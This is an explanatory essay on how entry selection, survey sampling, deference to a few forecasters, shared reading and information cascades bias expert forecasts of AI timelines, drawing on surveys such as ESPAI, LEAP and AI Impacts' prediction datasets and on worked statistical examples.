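# How selection and shared professional views bias expert opinion on AI timelines and risk

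## What expert forecasts of AI are, and why agreement among colleagues is hard to read

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of when machines will match or surpass people at various kinds of work, and of how much harm could follow. They come from researchers who build AI, people who study its dangers, economists and experienced forecasters. Governments and companies plan around these estimates, mostly because they have nothing more reliable.

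People who do similar work often hold similar opinions, which makes their estimates hard to use. Someone who asks ten colleagues at a laboratory when AI will reach human level may get ten answers within a few years of each other. If each colleague examined the evidence independently, their agreement is strong evidence. But one of them may have worked out an estimate that the others adopted, in which case the ten answers should count as one opinion. The person asking can't tell from the answers alone which of these happened.

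In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes many people in AI, AI safety and the allied rationalist and effective altruist communities as having "coalesced" around the view that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that systems far beyond human ability will quickly follow. In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) says that almost every discussion of AI safety Smith hears in San Francisco centres on such an intelligence explosion. Neither observation shows whether the shared view is right. Williams doubts that progress will be as fast as these people expect but thinks they have the direction correct.

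### How to read a timeline

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters usually give it as a median year, the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. A median of 2040 therefore leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later or never. The year a forecaster thinks most likely can fall well before the median if probability is concentrated in the nearer years and the rest is spread over many decades. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. They later added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

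A group forecast combines many such forecasts into one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated survey of researchers who publish in leading AI venues. The survey asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them that way. Each respondent gave three points, for instance the years by which HLMI seemed 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found that the average crossed 50% in 2047.

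That figure depends heavily on how the question is worded. Respondents who were asked to name a year for each given probability put even odds on HLMI within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those asked to give a probability for each given year. Other respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and their answers averaged out at 2116. That is about seventy years later than the date for HLMI, even though an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues do not know why they differ so much.

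Most AI timelines are judgements that can shift by decades when the question is rephrased. Grace and colleagues say there are no established methods for making such judgements well. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that forecasters can have a good track record on short-term questions, but that nobody has one on the arrival of human-level AI, because it hasn't happened yet.

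Some forecasters build explicit models, but these still depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has a model that estimates when an AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The original version extrapolated from the length of coding task that AI can complete. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows what length of task would correspond to replacing the engineers, and people disagree strongly about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which is enough to produce vastly different dates. So they added two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on company revenue. Readers can check the arithmetic, but each author at the AI Futures Project chose the weights for the three methods by personal judgement.

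Readers can check a calculation without knowing who did it, but to weigh an expert's judgement they need to know something about the expert and the people the expert talks to.

### How far apart the forecasts stand

Researchers usually collect timelines from the same few groups: people who publish AI papers, staff and leaders of AI companies, AI safety researchers, economists, the general public, and superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reviews several of these groups and finds that each has different weaknesses. Company leaders would be unlikely to hold their jobs if they were not bullish about AI, and they have funds to raise, but they also see the next generation of systems before anyone else does. Published researchers know the technology, but skill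 with a particular type of algorithm doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting a whole field. Superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but know less about the technology.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports new medians from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecasts are for the year in which more than half the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be some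 time after it is first available.

These medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. Panelists first gave the probability that it would, then estimated when, assuming it did. The median answers were 80% to the first question and, for the second, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who gave all of these answers would put the overall probability of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), reaching 50% around 2057.

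The AI Futures Project's forecasts are far earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, provided that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

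Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, falls between these two, with a median of 2040 for full automation. He discussed it with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, in an episode titled *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026).

The dates range from 2027 to 2050, but they refer to different events. An AI that takes over AI research could exist for some time before a commercial product outperforms professionals in every desk job at an acceptable price, and full automation appears to include physical work, which the LEAP definition leaves out. Even the same abbreviation can have different meanings. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project also uses HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every *cognitive* task, and the people who took its forecasting survey had a median of 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s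 No Time*, lists half a dozen events that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the first system with a given ability to the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

The forecasters also answered at different times. LEAP's panelists replied between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts.

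The gap between forecasters can look quite different when they forecast the same event. Patel asked Erdil and Kokotajlo how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, a runaway loop of AI improving AI, would produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo above 50%. That is a real disagreement, but Patel reports that neither thought the difference was huge, whereas comparing a median of 2040 with a forecast of 2027 suggests a much larger one.

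### Four causes of shared opinion

Suppose, then, that definitions and dates match, and ten colleagues still agree. There are four ordinary ways for that to come about.

Entry selection means that people choose or leave a field partly because of what they already believe about it. Most members of a running club will say that running isn't bad for the knees, because the people whose knees hurt have stopped coming. Similarly, someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to build a career on preventing its dangers. Selection doesn't always favour early dates, though. A university researcher who expects AI to transform everything within five years may leave for a company, and the average forecast in the department will then be later than before.

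Colleagues can agree because they have influenced one another. Suppose ten people in an office recommend the same dentist, but only one of them has been there and the other nine are repeating what that person said. All ten recommendations are then based on one visit. Nobody has lied or been foolish, and the nine may even be better off for repeating the advice if the one who went is a good judge of dentists.

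Selection into the sample can also distort the picture of expert opinion, and it has more to do with how opinions are collected than with the experts themselves. A restaurant's online reviews come mainly from diners who had a very good or very bad evening, so they may not represent diners as a whole. Similarly, the researchers who answer a survey, or the few experts journalists call, may not represent their field.

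Finally, colleagues may agree because they share knowledge. For example, ten mechanics listening to an engine might all correctly blame the timing belt because they know the sound of a bad one.

Entry selection and selection into the sample are both selection effects, which distort the range of opinions we observe because something connected with those opinions filters who we hear from. Influence changes what people think after they have entered the field. All three can produce agreement whatever the truth about AI may be. Shared knowledge is less able to do this, if it can at all, because experts who know the facts would have reached a different view had the facts been different.

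Suppose a visitor to a laboratory asks ten people when AI will reach some milestone, and all ten say "before 2035". Suppose also that a competent person who judges the evidence independently will give that answer 70% of the time if it is true and 30% of the time if it is false. Each independent answer then multiplies the odds that it is true by 7/3, so ten multiply them by about 4,800. If one person reached the answer independently and the other nine copied it, the ten answers together multiply the odds by only 7/3. If the laboratory hires only people who already say "before 2035", the visitor would have heard the same ten answers whether or not they were true, so the odds should not change.

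Real laboratories are a mixture. Some people enter a field *because* they know something, and their reasons are worth hearing, though the agreement of like-minded colleagues around them adds no further evidence. People who rely on the same source of knowledge can also share its errors. If the ten mechanics had all read the same diagnostic screen instead of listening to the engine, a fault in the screen would have misled them all.

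An outsider can see that colleagues agree about AI, but not why. Statisticians have met the same problem in studies of friendship. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) uses the example of two college friends, Pat and Lee, whose weight changes at about the same time. Both had recently been injured, and the injuries led them to become friends and also affected their weight, but an observer could think that one friend influenced the other. Friends also share surroundings, which can affect both of them at once. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that observation alone cannot in general separate similarity that existed before a social tie, influence through the tie, and the effect of a person's own traits. Separating them takes strong assumptions about how the process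 works, or very good data on what people were like beforehand. For opinions about AI, that data would have to include what colleagues believed before they took the job, which hardly anyone wrote down.

People who work together can still disagree. Sarma and colleagues observe that experts who share a background, an employer and a body of evidence are still often far apart on how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. For example, the research institute Epoch AI recorded a conversation in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked there, set out contrasting timelines for AGI.

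In November 2026 several forecasters revised their timelines, and the causes are hard to separate. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, and estimated that the company's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. Lifland and colleagues named METR's report as the biggest source for their new dates. Three days later Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, went from expecting "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting superintelligence by 2030. Patel cited the same METR report and AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to verify, and thanked Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for help with the research and writing. Mowshowitz saw many other people revising their timelines in response to METR, and complained that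 they should have done so months earlier because of what the companies were already saying.

A reader who treats these forecasts as independent support for early dates is probably counting some of the same evidence more than once. The evidence may still be excellent, and if METR measured correctly, the forecasters who changed their dates were right to do so. But METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, also reports that METR removed from the public version the detailed evidence for one of its main steps, the finding that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders therefore cannot check that step, and any mistake in it would carry over into every forecast that relies on the report.

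## How people's beliefs decide which field they enter

Before people meet their colleagues in a field, their beliefs have already affected whether they enter it, and surveys of the field miss those whose beliefs kept them out.

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* sets out what this should do to AI timelines. AI Impacts is the research group that runs ESPAI, and its argument goes as follows:

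- A person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on things that have little to do with it, such as general optimism and a view of how past technologies developed.
- People who start out optimistic about progress in AI are more likely to enter the field.
- Inside the field, people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to work on it directly, as "AGI researchers".
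- The field's average forecast is therefore earlier than it would be if someone had picked people at random and made them equally well informed. The average among AGI researchers is earlier still.

"Optimistic" here only means expecting AI soon. Someone can expect it soon and dread it.

At the end of that argument, AI Impacts compares experts with an imaginary group of people who know everything the experts know but never chose the field, not with the public, who know less. Nobody can survey the imaginary group, so researchers have to estimate the size of the bias from indirect evidence.

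The argument applies to forecasts that depend on personal judgement, as most timelines do, but not to those that come from an explicit procedure others can check for such biases.

Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, showed that rational people who start from different beliefs tend to be overoptimistic about whatever they choose to do. Each picks the option that looks most likely to succeed, and people are more likely to favor an option they have overestimated. Similarly, a homeowner who accepts the lowest of ten quotes often hires a builder who underestimated the job. By the same logic, an AGI researcher need not be optimistic by temperament and may just be someone whose honest guess about when AGI will arrive happened to be too early.

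### What sorting does to an average

Suppose that everyone who might become an AI researcher makes a first guess at how many years away human-level AI is. The guesses follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds fall between 20 and 60 years. Only the people who guess under 30 years, about 31% of the pool, enter the field.

The mean of the part of a normal curve below a cut-off is

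mean of entrants = μ − σ × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (cut-off − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the mean of the whole pool, σ is its standard deviation, φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. With a cut-off of 30, z is −0.5, φ(z) is 0.352 and Φ(z) is 0.309. The entrants' mean is then 40 − 20 × 1.14, or about 17 years. (A normal curve allows a few guesses below zero, which make no sense. Without them the mean is 19.)

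The entrants expect human-level AI 23 years sooner than the pool they came from, even though nobody reasoned badly. They made their estimates in the same way as everyone else, then chose a career that fitted those estimates.

People revise their forecasts as they learn from working in the field. Suppose that each person eventually gives 75% of the weight to this experience and 25% to their first guess, and that the experience is unbiased and points to 40 years on average. The average forecast becomes 0.25 × 17 + 0.75 × 40, or about 34 years, so about 6 of the original 23 years of bias remain. If experience got only half the weight, about 11 years would remain.

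AI Impacts points out that this sorting does not bias anything by itself. In the example, the 69% who stayed out have a mean first guess of about 50 years, so a poll of the whole pool would still average 40. The bias appears when some groups supply more of the predictions than others. If the entrants supplied 80% of the first guesses collected, the average would fall to about 24 years. Of the surveys AI Impacts had on record, 80% were aimed at AI or AGI researchers, and around half of those were aimed specifically at AGI researchers.

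The example also shows why a gap between two groups overstates the bias in either of them. Before any learning, the two groups' predictions are 33 years apart, with the entrants' 23 years too early and the non-entrants' 10 years too late. AI Impacts recognises this but attributes most of the error to the entrants, because the people who stay out of a field usually far outnumber those who enter it.

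### The record of public predictions

The evidence that AI Impacts used came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with risks from AI, which had paid two people to collect public predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how its staff cleaned the collection, removing duplicates, survey averages and repeated predictions by the same person, and adding a few that were missing. The number of predictions fell from 95 to 65. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the medians for those made since 2000:

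| Group | Statements | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median prediction is 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, which is 50 years earlier than that of the "others". AI Impacts treats these gaps as rough upper limits on the selection bias between the groups. Since researchers make most of the predictions, it concludes that predictions as a whole are probably too early "by roughly decades".

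The analysis in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) rests on only 41 statements. About 85% of the AGI researchers, or 11 of 13, gave earlier dates than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance roughly 3% to 6% of the time. So the AGI researchers probably expected AI sooner, but the sample is too small to estimate precisely how much sooner. The group of "others" has only six people, too few to support conclusions about people outside AI. Grace declined to read much into the difference between them and the futurists, because the colleague who sorted people into groups may have called someone a futurist for sounding confident about futuristic technology. That colleague relied mostly on personal knowledge of the fields and the people, and probably already knew some of their predictions.

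The recorded years are also imprecise. AI Impacts recorded the earliest year by which a statement implied that human-level AI was more likely than not. Someone who expects it in 2030, but was only asked about 2060 and said yes, is recorded as 2060. The statements were also spread over at least twelve years, and AI Impacts had not checked whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier than the rest.

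Everyone in the dataset had also chosen to make a public prediction, which is a separate filter from choosing a career. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post for the researcher Kaj Sotala, compares the original collection with a poll that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Of the 63 experts whose answers the post lists, 46 thought adult-level AI was fifty or more years away, while the published predictions gave noticeably earlier dates. Some of AI researchers' apparent optimism could therefore come from those who like to make predictions.

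Inviting people to respond reduces that problem, and the gap is smaller when researchers do this. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to four groups in 2012 and 2013 and asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among 72 people from two AGI conferences, and 2050 both among 29 of the most-cited authors in AI and among 26 members of the Greek association for AI. The gap was therefore ten years rather than eighteen. In the worked example, entrants and non-entrants still differ by about 8 years after learning from the same experience, so selection could plausibly account for a gap of this size, but other choices of spread and cut-off would give quite different figures.

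Some other answers in Müller and Bostrom's survey fit the selection explanation less well. Their fourth group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where many people were critical of large claims about easy progress. If beliefs strictly sorted people into groups, this group should have given the latest dates, but its median was 2048, slightly earlier than the technical groups' medians. The Greek researchers also gave 2020 as the year by which machines would have a 10% chance of reaching this level, two years earlier than the AGI enthusiasts did.

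The sorting looks much stronger between conferences. In AI Impacts' *AGI-11 survey*, nearly half of 60 people who attended a 2011 AGI conference believed AGI would appear before 2030. In January of the same year, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011) polled people at a machine intelligence conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The 35 who answered gave a median year of 2050 for even odds of human-level AI, and the earliest year anyone gave was 2030. Both audiences cared enough about human-level AI to spend days discussing it, but someone who attended only one of the meetings would have formed a very different view of expert opinion from someone who attended only the other.

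### Other explanations for the same gap

Selection is only one reason AGI researchers might expect AI sooner. Grace also considers the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. If researchers trying to build AGI share this habit, they will give early dates for it. AI Impacts adds wishful thinking and self-serving bias. Or AGI researchers may simply be right, because they are close enough to the work to see what is coming before the news reaches others. In that case, other AI researchers, being partly informed, would give dates between theirs and the public's, much as they do in the table.

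Grace considered whether the shapes of the groups' distributions could separate these explanations, and concluded that they couldn't. In the worked example, counting from the soonest prediction to the latest, the gap between the entrants' first guesses and those of the whole pool is about 12 years at the tenth percentile, 20 at the median and 37 at the ninetieth. If there were no selection, and the planning fallacy made AGI researchers halve every estimate, the gaps would be 7, 20 and 33 years. In the real data, AI Impacts found that the gap widened from around 5 years among the soonest predictions to at least 60 among the latest. Both explanations predict this general pattern, and the curves they predict are too similar to tell apart with only 29 statements.

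A spreadsheet error led Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala to conclude in 2012 that experts' predictions in the original MIRI collection were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* identified the error a few years later, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had apparently mistaken a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction for a list of experts, so Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then compared AI Impacts' four groups instead. Of the AGI researchers' predictions, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for the "others". The groups differ, but the comparison can't show whether knowledge is the reason.

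AI Impacts mentions one piece of evidence on the other side, the Future of Humanity Institute's poll, which it takes to suggest that computer scientists and other academics hold similar views. If optimism drew people into computing, the computer scientists should have given earlier dates for AI. But the poll hardly tests this, because the groups were small and the dates aren't among the answers it reports comparing between fields. Sandberg and Bostrom had eight people from AI and robotics, eight from computer science and engineering, and six philosophers. They report no significant differences between fields on who would develop AI, what the outcome would be, what type of AI it would be, how expert people felt, or whether IBM's Watson computer would win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

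AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey* notes that a conference on the effects of AI attracts researchers who think those effects will be large and soon. A philosopher who attends is unlikely to be typical of philosophers. If all the attendees were selected this way, the poll could show no differences between professions even if those differences are large outside the conference.

A better check on whether optimists enter computing would start with the general public. *High-level machine intelligence* reports a survey of 2,000 people in the United States. The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence at 54% by 2028, far sooner than experts predicted in surveys of the time. This is almost the reverse of the AI Impacts table, where the six "others" had a median of 2101. The 195 respondents with a degree in computer science or engineering were no more optimistic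 than the rest. Both groups gave a median chance of 70% by 2038, but by 2068 the median was 73% for those with such a degree and 88% for those without.

This is evidence against the simple view that enthusiasts study computing and sceptics don't, but it doesn't refute it. A computing degree is not the same as a career in AI, and the degree itself may have made some students less optimistic than they were when they enrolled. Checking that would have required asking them about their views beforehand.

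The premise that timelines depend on more than knowledge is easier to accept. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from two leading machine learning conferences and found that those with a first degree from Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those with one from North America. The 2016 ESPAI round had found something similar. People who publish at the same conferences seem unlikely to differ this much in what they know about AI. However, when Zhang and colleagues also accounted for the survey's design, only the wording of the question still significantly predicted the answers. That result is also consistent with the premise, because the effect of wording is separate from what respondents know about AI.

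Grace found it hard to imagine that selection played no part in the gap between AGI researchers and others, and that seems right, since people consider a field's prospects before they join it. A bias of some years among people who work directly on AGI is a more reasonable guess than "decades". The larger estimate attributes the whole gap to selection, though several other causes also help explain it, and it comes from a dataset where the gap was larger than in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

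### People who enter for other reasons

The worked example assumes that only a person's timeline decides whether they enter. People also choose jobs for the pay, because a problem interests them, or because a friend already works there, which weakens the effect. If the same 31% of the pool enters, but the correlation between a person's guess and their inclination to enter is only 0.3, the initial bias falls from 23 years to about 7. After learning, less than 2 years of bias remain.

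The mix of people entering a field can change, as it has at Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose followers came to rank AI among the most neglected risks to humanity. The company now has more than 5,000 employees and has sold shares to the public. Someone who joined in 2021 very probably had strong beliefs about AI already, while someone who joins in 2026 may be drawn mainly by the salary. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

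Employers select as well. Mills writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, and that every candidate goes through a "culture interview". One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Two former employees said this question was added later. An interview like this favours people who think AI is dangerous enough to justify that decision, and people who can guess which answer the interviewer wants. So even if people now apply for more varied reasons, those who are hired may still resemble the earlier staff.

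Beliefs about AI can also affect how attractive the pay is. AI companies pay partly in shares, which are worth more to someone who expects AI to transform the economy than to someone who expects a slump. Some engineers who truthfully say they joined for the money may not have joined if they hadn't expected AI to transform the economy soon.

Selection can also push a field's forecasts later. A doctorate takes years, so people who expect AI to advance rapidly will avoid specialising in a method they think will be obsolete by the time they finish. People who expect slow progress have no such reason to avoid it. If a subfield attracted only people whose first guess was over 50 years, the same arithmetic shows that entrants' first guesses would average about 63 years, and their forecasts would still be about 6 years too late after learning. Van den Steen's argument also applies, since researchers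 will tend to choose methods whose useful life they have overestimated.

Müller and Bostrom found signs that researchers sort into groups by the methods they favor. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, 46% of the AGI conference group included whole brain emulation (copying a brain in software), but none of the most-cited authors did. Some of these people presumably chose their field because of such views, and others acquired the views there. Senior researchers who built their careers on established methods could easily be too cautious about new ones, in which case their own error would explain part of the gap between them and the AGI researchers.

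Selection also happens when people leave. Some of the most bullish researchers leave universities and some of the most worried staff leave companies, so a survey taken afterwards doesn't count either group at their former workplaces.

### Opinions before and after entry

Researchers could separate selection from the effect of working in the field by asking a large group of students for their forecasts, then asking them again a few years later, after some had gone into AI. The initial gap between future entrants and the rest would measure selection. To estimate the field's effect, researchers could compare how much entrants' views later changed with the change among people who started with the same views but stayed out. This comparison would not show how much of the effect came from evidence and how much from colleagues' opinions.

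Random admission would make the comparison cleaner. If an AI training programme had twice as many suitable applicants as places and drew lots, those admitted and those rejected would start with the same beliefs on average, so any later difference would come from the programme. More simply, companies could ask new employees for a forecast on their first day.

Nobody appears to have published opinions of this kind. The closest thing is a small panel in the survey by Zhang and colleagues, who in 2019 recontacted the 352 researchers who had answered ESPAI's first round in 2016. They could match 49 people's forecasts across the two years, and they knew of no earlier study that had re-interviewed the same people about AI progress. The panel gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062 in the first survey and by 2076 in the second, so the forecast moved from 46 years away to 57.

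If researchers' first guesses are too early and experience corrects them, their forecasts would move later, as they did here. But the change was not statistically significant, and all 49 had already published AI research by 2016, so they may already have done most of their learning. Experience evidently doesn't push every forecast later, since researchers' forecasts for particular tasks moved earlier over the same three years. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected an AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, while the researchers surveyed in 2019 expected it by 2034.

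The largest recent comparison between insiders and outsiders has the same gap in its data. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. The samples included 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the work. It also reports that the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, and that the researchers attributed the difference in expectations to different experience of AI.

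Some evidence suggests that Anthropic staff expect faster progress because of what they have seen at work. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a suitable task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. People who have watched their own work speed up that much have a good reason to expect more. But people who already expected rapid progress are also the most likely to apply to Anthropic, and they would give the same answers about 2030. The two groups' agreement about present-day AI doesn't show which explanation is right, because staff could see today's systems the same way as everyone else and still have learned more about how fast those systems are improving.

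Comparing the newest employees with long-serving ones would help a little. If people in their first week are already at 91%, the company can't have taught them that view. But someone hired in 2026 may have joined for quite different reasons from someone hired in 2021, and may have used Anthropic's models every day for years before applying.

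## How colleagues come to agree, and how many independent opinions remain

People whose timelines differ by decades when they join a company may be within five years of each other a few years later.

Colleagues can come to agree on a timeline without anyone being careless. They usually ask a new employee for a timeline before the employee has had time to work one out, so the employee sensibly adopts the view of someone who has spent years on the question. The employee then reads the reports that colleagues recommend, which tend to be the ones that shaped the colleagues' own views. When the next person joins and asks around, the employee's answer counts as another opinion in favour of that date, even though the employee took it from someone else. Anyone who still disagrees has to keep explaining why, which is tiring and may damage their standing.

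### Deference to a few forecasters

An independent impression is what a person believes from the arguments and evidence alone. Deference means giving weight to what other people believe because they seem trustworthy, without going through their arguments. Deference often makes a forecast more accurate, but it causes problems when someone reports a view that includes a lot of it and the listener mistakes that view for an independent impression.

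A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, raises the suspicion that people in the effective altruism community constantly treat each other's timelines as independent when everything they know comes from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Many people there report timelines, but few seem to have formed their own, and they rarely say how they got them. Treating these dates as independent would make people too confident, and those who talk to each other a lot would drift towards similar dates for no good reason. The post gives no data to support the number ten.

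One reader replied with an example from 2018. More than a dozen people had told this reader that AI would very soon pass a certain threshold, and when asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. The reader questioned a couple of them further and traced the belief to Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. AI did pass the threshold about a year later, but anyone who treated these people's views as a dozen independent forecasts was counting Hassabis's opinion many times.

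People can also defer without noticing. Another reader pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away" along with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when they were swayed by the speaker's reputation. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments or never heard them.

The post invited readers to take a survey on whom they defer to about timelines. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, a forum popular with rationalists, answered it, and the organisers published the results in March 2023. Respondents named their first, second and third choices. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on timelines for the funder Open Philanthropy. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next,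 well ahead of everyone else. The results were broadly the same when the organisers gave first choices more weight.

Five people therefore received a large share of the deference, and their views were not fully independent. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano in one cluster because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments.

The number of people who named themselves is some evidence against the suspicion. But the post describes someone who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030. That person could reasonably answer "myself", though most of the thinking was Cotra's. Respondents may also have overstated their independence, since their community admires people who think for themselves. And some of the people named less often probably deferred to Cotra or Kokotajlo, in which case the survey understates how concentrated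 the sources were.

Anyone could take the survey, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of the two forums, let alone of AI researchers. They ranked their choices but did not say how much weight they gave each one. They answered just before ChatGPT came out, and a survey today might produce different names. The results make it plausible that a handful of people strongly influenced views on timelines in this community, but they don't measure how strong that influence was.

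### Reading the same reports

Colleagues who never defer to anyone can still reach the same conclusion because they read the same things. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, studied how a decision maker should combine the opinions of experts who share information. Suppose two experts have each read five reports, four of which they have in common. Together they have read six different reports, so giving their joint opinion the weight of ten counts four reports twice.

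Cotra's report, known as Bio Anchors, is a good example of shared reading. It estimates the computing power needed to train a transformative AI system, using biological comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* also appeared on LessWrong, where readers argued about how good Cotra's report was. One said that the same method, applied to machine vision, would have predicted computing requirements many times higher than the real ones. Another called the report the best public model by many measures but agreed that its estimates were orders of magnitude too high.

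If they were right, everyone who kept that part of the framework and changed the other numbers shared an error that made their timelines too late. A shared error can push forecasts later even in a community that worries about AI arriving soon.

### Information cascades

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how rational people can end up ignoring their own evidence. In its basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. Each person has a private signal that is right with probability *p*, and can see all earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

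Suppose that the choice is whether to bet that AI will reach some milestone before 2035, and that *p* is 0.7.

1. The first person follows their own signal.
2. The second person can work out the first person's signal from the choice. If the second person's own signal agrees, they choose the same. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third person copies them whatever their own signal is, because two matching choices are stronger evidence than one signal.
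4. The fourth person knows that the third would have copied regardless, and so learns nothing from the third choice. The fourth is in the same position as the third was and copies too, as does everyone afterwards.

If the first two chose differently, their choices cancel out and the third person starts the process again.

The first two people start a correct cascade 59.5% of the time and a wrong one 19.5% of the time. In the remaining 21% of cases there is no cascade yet, but after ten people the chance that none has started is well under 0.1%. The probability that the group ends up in the correct cascade is

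p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

or about 75% when *p* is 0.7. A single person relying on their own signal would be right 70% of the time, so a line of a thousand people does hardly any better than one person. If just eleven people had written down their answers before seeing anyone else's, the majority would have been right 92% of the time.

Having the best-informed person go first can even hurt. If that person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person copies immediately, and the whole cascade is based on one signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that everyone from the third person onwards would be better off if the first person were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second would then use their own information. A laboratory where the most respected forecaster speaks first at meetings may have this problem.

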